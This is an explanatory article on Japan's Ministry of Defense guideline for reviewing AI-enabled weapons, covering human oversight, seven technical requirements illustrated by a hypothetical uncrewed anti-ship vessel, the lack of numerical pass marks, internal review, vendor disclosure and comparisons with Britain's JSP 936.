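According to 日本時事新聞, the ministry says people must set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, monitor and supervise what it does, and be able to intervene when necessary. The ministry also wants training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For command systems, it wants AI to narrow down information and options so that commanders can decide faster, and it rejects letting AI make the decisions.

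The Vision, however, allows more automation of routine checks. The ministry plans to move from having people merely confirm the AI's outputs to supervision that depends on the use and the risk. This may improve oversight if it replaces an officer who approves hundreds of outputs without reading them, but it may also mean that nobody looks at a particular output before the system acts on it. That is compatible with "ultimate" command, because a commander can keep final authority while delegating earlier steps.

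In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, Kojima Hiroaki (2026) quotes Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi as saying at that day's press conference that the Vision aims to turn AI and data into power to protect Japan and to connect the forces' capabilities. Kojima regards the 2024 strategy as somewhat restrained and the Vision as a move toward more active use.

In the Vision, the ministry restated Japan's declaration that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. A-2 is firmer in one respect, because it requires officials to cancel a project that does not meet it. The Vision could still help reviewers decide whether human judgment is "appropriate" under A-2. They could ask who sets a weapon's purpose, what limits its authority, and whether the operator can follow its actions and intervene in time.

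## The technical review and who carries out the checks

Under the guideline from Japan's Ministry of Defense, technical reviewers of high-risk projects confirm that the prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting Requirement A after the forces deploy it, and that the developers have taken suitable measures to reduce its risks. For example, if the legal and policy reviewers approved a weapon because an operator would be able to stop it, the technical reviewers have to find out whether the stop control works in time and whether the operator would know when to use it.

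The ministry gives four examples of when to hold the review: before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. The guideline does not state what happens to a project that fails this review. Presumably the developers fix the problem and submit the project for review again.

### The seven technical requirements

Requirement B has seven parts with 17 review questions, which the table shortens.

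| Requirement | What reviewers ask |
| --- | --- |
| B-1, human responsibility | Can the operator intervene and control the system at the right time and to the right degree? Does the design clearly define the roles of the AI and the operator, and the operator's responsibility? |
| B-2, operator understanding | Can operators learn how the system behaves and where its limits are? Does the design prevent excessive reliance? Can operators improve the system when they notice a malfunction? |
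| B-3, fairness | Are the fairness requirements for the dataset clear? Does the model's bias stay within an acceptable level, and is there a way to correct problems? |
| B-4, verifiability and transparency | Are the methods, data and algorithms clear enough for later verification? Who is accountable in the development organization, including at companies? |
| B-5, reliability and validity | Do the tests use varied metrics? Have the developers considered using data that simulate operations at every stage? Does connected equipment stay reliable? Is the system easy to maintain? Have the developers considered security measures? |
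| B-6, safety | Does the design include a mechanism that reduces the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents? |
| B-7, legal compliance | Have the developers considered how to prevent breaches of law and internal regulations during operation? |

For a weapon, B-1 depends largely on whether the operator has enough time to intervene. If a drone dives ten seconds after it shows the operator a target, and the operator needs fifteen seconds to recognize a civilian bus, a cancel button gives no real control. B-2 addresses overreliance, which builds up over time. An operator who has seen a system identify 500 targets correctly may stop checking the next one, so the design has to keep the operator alert, for instance through exercises with deliberate errors.

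Fairness in civilian AI usually concerns attributes such as gender and race. In target recognition, bias means that a model makes more mistakes about certain objects, places or conditions. Suppose most warship pictures in a dataset were taken on the open sea and most fishing-boat pictures in harbors. The model may learn to treat open water as a sign of a warship, which endangers fishermen far from shore. If developers collected many pictures of Japanese boats and few of foreign ones, foreign crews face a higher risk. Average accuracy can hide both problems when such boats make up a small part of the test data.

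B-4 matters most after something has gone wrong, when investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what data the developers trained it on and whether anyone already knew of the weakness. B-5 also covers the equipment around the AI, because a recognition program that overloads a ship's computer could slow the ship's missile defense.

B-6 often means that a weapon holds fire when its sensors fail. This default does not suit every system, since the next missile may sink a ship whose defensive gun holds fire. B-7 overlaps with the legal condition A-1, but at this stage reviewers have a design or a prototype to examine. They can check, for example, whether an updated list of protected sites reaches the weapon.

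### A surface vessel at the four milestones

In a hypothetical project, an uncrewed vessel carries anti-ship missiles. Its AI labels each ship in its camera images as a warship, a civilian ship or unknown, and an operator ashore decides whether to fire. The ministry's appendix lists 14 tools that could help such a project collect evidence.

Before the project starts, there is no model to test, so the evidence consists of plans. The project office explains that the AI labels ships and that the operator must check each label against radar and radio signals (B-1). It lists the ship types, sea areas and weather that the training data must cover (B-3), and names the accountable people in the office and at the contractor (B-4). It should also settle which records the contractor will hand over, because the ministry has less bargaining power after it signs the contract.

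Before design approval, reviewers can check whether the operator's screen shows the picture and the model's uncertainty along with the label "warship", since an operator who sees only the label is more likely to trust it without looking again (B-2). A safety mechanism could block a launch whenever the label is "unknown" or the communications link is down (B-6). The developers could submit a data card, which describes what a dataset contains and how they made it, and start a model card, which does the same for the model (B-4). A threat model would list the ways an enemy might attack the AI (B-5).

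Before testing, the developers can try the trained model on pictures it has not seen. With the What-If Tool, they can compare its performance on different subsets, such as large ships by day and small boats at night (B-3). EQUI(NE2) gives each prediction a confidence score and an outlier score. If the camera picks up an unusual research ship, the model may label it a warship with high confidence, but a high outlier score would indicate that the picture is unlike the training data. The developers can also use a library of adversarial attacks to measure how often an enemy could fool the model, perhaps with a paint pattern that makes a warship look like a ferry (B-5).

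**Before operation**, reviewers can use results from sea trials with real operators. The appendix suggests the Trust in Autonomous Systems Test, a survey of nine questions, such as whether people understand a system's limitations (B-2). Because operators may trust an unreliable model, a better check would combine the survey with an exercise in which trainers insert wrong labels and count how many the operators catch. Drift detection software can then compare incoming pictures with the training data and warn when they diverge, as they might in the vessel's first winter (B-2 and B-5).

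The appendix lists no tools for B-1 or B-7, although these are the technical requirements closest to Requirement A. For the vessel, the evidence would have to come from timed trials of the operator's controls and from lawyers' review of the operating procedures.

### No numerical pass marks

The guideline requires bias and performance to stay at "acceptable" levels but gives no figure for either, and it sets no error rate, confidence level or reaction time that a system must achieve. The appendix lists nine aspects developers can measure, including correctness, robustness and processing speed, but gives no thresholds for them.

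A single numerical threshold would be hard to apply to every weapon. Suppose the vessel meets 1,000 ships, 20 of which are warships, and its model recognizes 95 percent of the warships but mislabels 2 percent of the civilian ships as warships. The model classifies about 98 percent of the ships correctly, but it flags 19 warships and about 20 civilian ships, so about half the ships it flags are civilian. Reviewers might accept this if the operator has ten minutes to examine each flagged ship, but should reject it if the operator has ten seconds.

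This is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but each project can still have its own. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires projects to define performance targets for the conditions in which a system will operate, and to demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. Japanese reviewers could require something similar before testing starts, because a project office that chooses its limits after seeing the results can always pass.

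Publishing the exact figures for a weapon would tell an enemy how often it fails. The ministry could avoid this by publishing the method for setting limits and keeping the limits secret.

### Retraining and the handover to units

The Japanese and English versions of the appendix differ on one of the B-5 questions. The Japanese appendix quotes a question on whether developers have considered the effects of retraining (*saigakushū*) during the operational stage. The main checklist does not contain that question in either language. The checklist's question covers only the use of data that simulate operations, up to the end of research and development, and the English appendix quotes that wording. The Japanese sentence may be left over from an earlier draft, but the Ministry of Defense has not explained the difference.

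Losing this question matters because retraining can make the vessel's model worse at recognizing ships it used to label correctly, and the sea trial results would then no longer apply to the model in use. A project office that follows only the checklist could reach the last milestone without a plan for this, even though B-5 calls for acceptable performance throughout the system's life.

The ministry partly addresses this problem by recommending that ATLA work from the concept stage with the units that will use the system, supply its data and maintain it. These units can try out a prototype, evaluate it and return it for improvement as often as necessary before they take over risk management. In the vessel's first trial, sailors might discover that spray on the camera causes false labels, and the developers could still change the design cheaply.

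The guideline does not specify who must agree to the handover when a system moves from development to use. Under the British directive, each major defense organization has a responsible AI senior officer. The officer handing over a system must make sure that the receiving organization has proper accountability arrangements, and the new officer must understand and accept the risk. A similar requirement in Japan would prevent a unit from receiving a model without an explanation of its weaknesses.

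### Reliance on the American toolkit

All 14 tools in the appendix come from the RAI Toolkit, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the US Department of Defense published. The ministry presents them as an example, so a project can use others. Some are poorly suited to weapons. For example, FairML analyzes how a model's predictions relate to attributes such as gender and race, and the vessel's developers would have to replace those attributes with ship type, flag or weather.

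It is unclear whether the Pentagon still maintains the toolkit. American policy changed in January 2026, but that does not prove that the office has abandoned its tools. Even if it had, Japan would not lose all of them, because most are open-source and companies such as IBM and Hugging Face created some of them. But the ministry also based two B-5 questions on the American office's guidance for testing AI, and it would have to update those questions itself if the guidance became outdated.

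### Officials who review their own ministry

Both reviews are internal. In the technical review, staff with specialist knowledge of AI question the project office and seek opinions from outside experts "as necessary". The ministry's Japanese overview gives the two bodies only generic names, roughly "internal AI meeting" for the legal and policy review and "internal expert meeting" for the technical one. It marks both bodies and the project office with the character for "government", and only the outside experts with the character for "private".

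The Japan Times raised two objections. The first is that objectivity and reliability remain a key challenge because ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. Reviewers may share the project office's wish to get AI into service quickly, and one who blocks a colleague's project may later have to work for that colleague. The guideline does not require reviewers to come from outside ATLA and gives outside experts no vote.

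There are practical reasons for keeping the reviews internal. An outsider who learns which warships the vessel fails to recognize would also know how to get past it. Officials know how the forces would use the vessel, which an academic might not. Officials can also meet at short notice, which matters when developers change software often. Goussac and Boulanin report that representatives of the defense companies Palantir and Anduril told British members of parliament that their AI products develop over weeks or months.

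The technical review is stricter than the ministry's usual practice because it uses a separate panel of specialists. The ministry's general rules for evaluating research and development rely mainly on self-checks by the body responsible for the project. The panel is an improvement, even if its members work for the same ministry.

The case for internal review is weakest on expertise. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, describes the AI offices in Japan's defense institutions as still small. The Self-Defense Forces have trouble recruiting IT specialists, and Japan is short of software engineers overall. The ministry has paid for outside advice on AI since fiscal 2020. In fiscal 2025 it budgeted 118 million yen for such advisers and for staff training, a modest sum if those people must also review complex weapons.

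Secrecy need not exclude outsiders either. ATLA already has an organizationally independent external evaluation committee that collects outside scholars' views on the technical side of research projects and reports on them. The committee is meant to improve planning and does not decide whether a weapon may go ahead, but the ministry could use it as a model and put two or three security-cleared outsiders on every technical review. They would see the same evidence as the officials and could record a dissent, which would make it harder to approve a weak project.

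### What companies disclose

The Japan Times's other objection is that the review depends on how much companies reveal about their proprietary AI. B-4 calls for clarity about data and algorithms that a company may regard as its most valuable secrets.

Even without full disclosure, reviewers can run the vessel's model on their own pictures, measure its errors and attack it with altered images. But they cannot test every condition at sea, and these tests may not reveal why the model fails or whether somebody tampered with the training data. The contractor may not know these things either if it built its product on another company's model.

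Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments need their own ability to test suppliers' claims, and that contracts should specify what a supplier must deliver and prove. The British directive allows other ways of reaching a sufficient understanding when there are good reasons to withhold full visibility. In Japan, a contractor could let a few reviewers inspect its training data on its own premises, without handing over a copy. This would protect the company's secrets from competitors and still give the reviewers more evidence than the company's own description.

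The duty to name an accountable person also gives reviewers someone to question if the contractor's data card omits a known gap, and it gives that person a reason to check the card before submitting it. But the guideline sets no penalty for a poor answer, and the named employee may still have orders to protect the company's secrets.

The ministry's bargaining position depends on whether it can choose another supplier. Kojima reports that in the Defense AI Vision of November 2026, the ministry wants to keep the core ability to evaluate AI within Japan, and to be able to update, stop or replace systems without depending too heavily on one company. The Straits Times also lists avoiding dependence on a single vendor among the ministry's aims. Kojima considers this difficult because American companies dominate the market. If the ministry succeeds, reviewers will find it easier to reject a product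 whose maker refuses to explain it.

### Who approves the riskiest systems

Britain also relies heavily on officials, but its directive ties the level of approval to the level of risk. Project teams assess the likelihood and severity of any harm that remains after safeguards. Individual defense organizations can approve minor and moderate risks, while major risks go to a body that oversees all of defense. Severe and critical risks go to the UK Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

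Japan's guideline has a single high-risk class and does not tie the level of approval to the risk, so the vessel and a much more dangerous weapon could go to officials of the same rank. The British arrangement moves the hardest decisions away from the people who run the project, though it does not make the reviewers independent of the ministry. Japan could adopt this rule without bringing in anyone from outside the ministry.

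### Public evidence since June 2025

As of December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published any review result, announced that it cancelled a project under the guideline, or formally named the members of either review body. This does not mean that no reviews have taken place. The ministry has reason to keep a rejected weapon concept secret, and Hinata-Yamaguchi describes many of its AI projects as early-stage.

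Because of the silence, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the reviewers have ever refused anything, so The Japan Times's first objection is still hard to answer. In Britain, the boards of the major defense organizations must send the second most senior civil servant an annual statement on the ethics of their AI, with evidence that others can audit. Japan's ministry could go further and publish how many projects it reviewed, sent back and cancelled each year. With only a few projects, those numbers might identify one of them, so the ministry might have to combine figures from several years.
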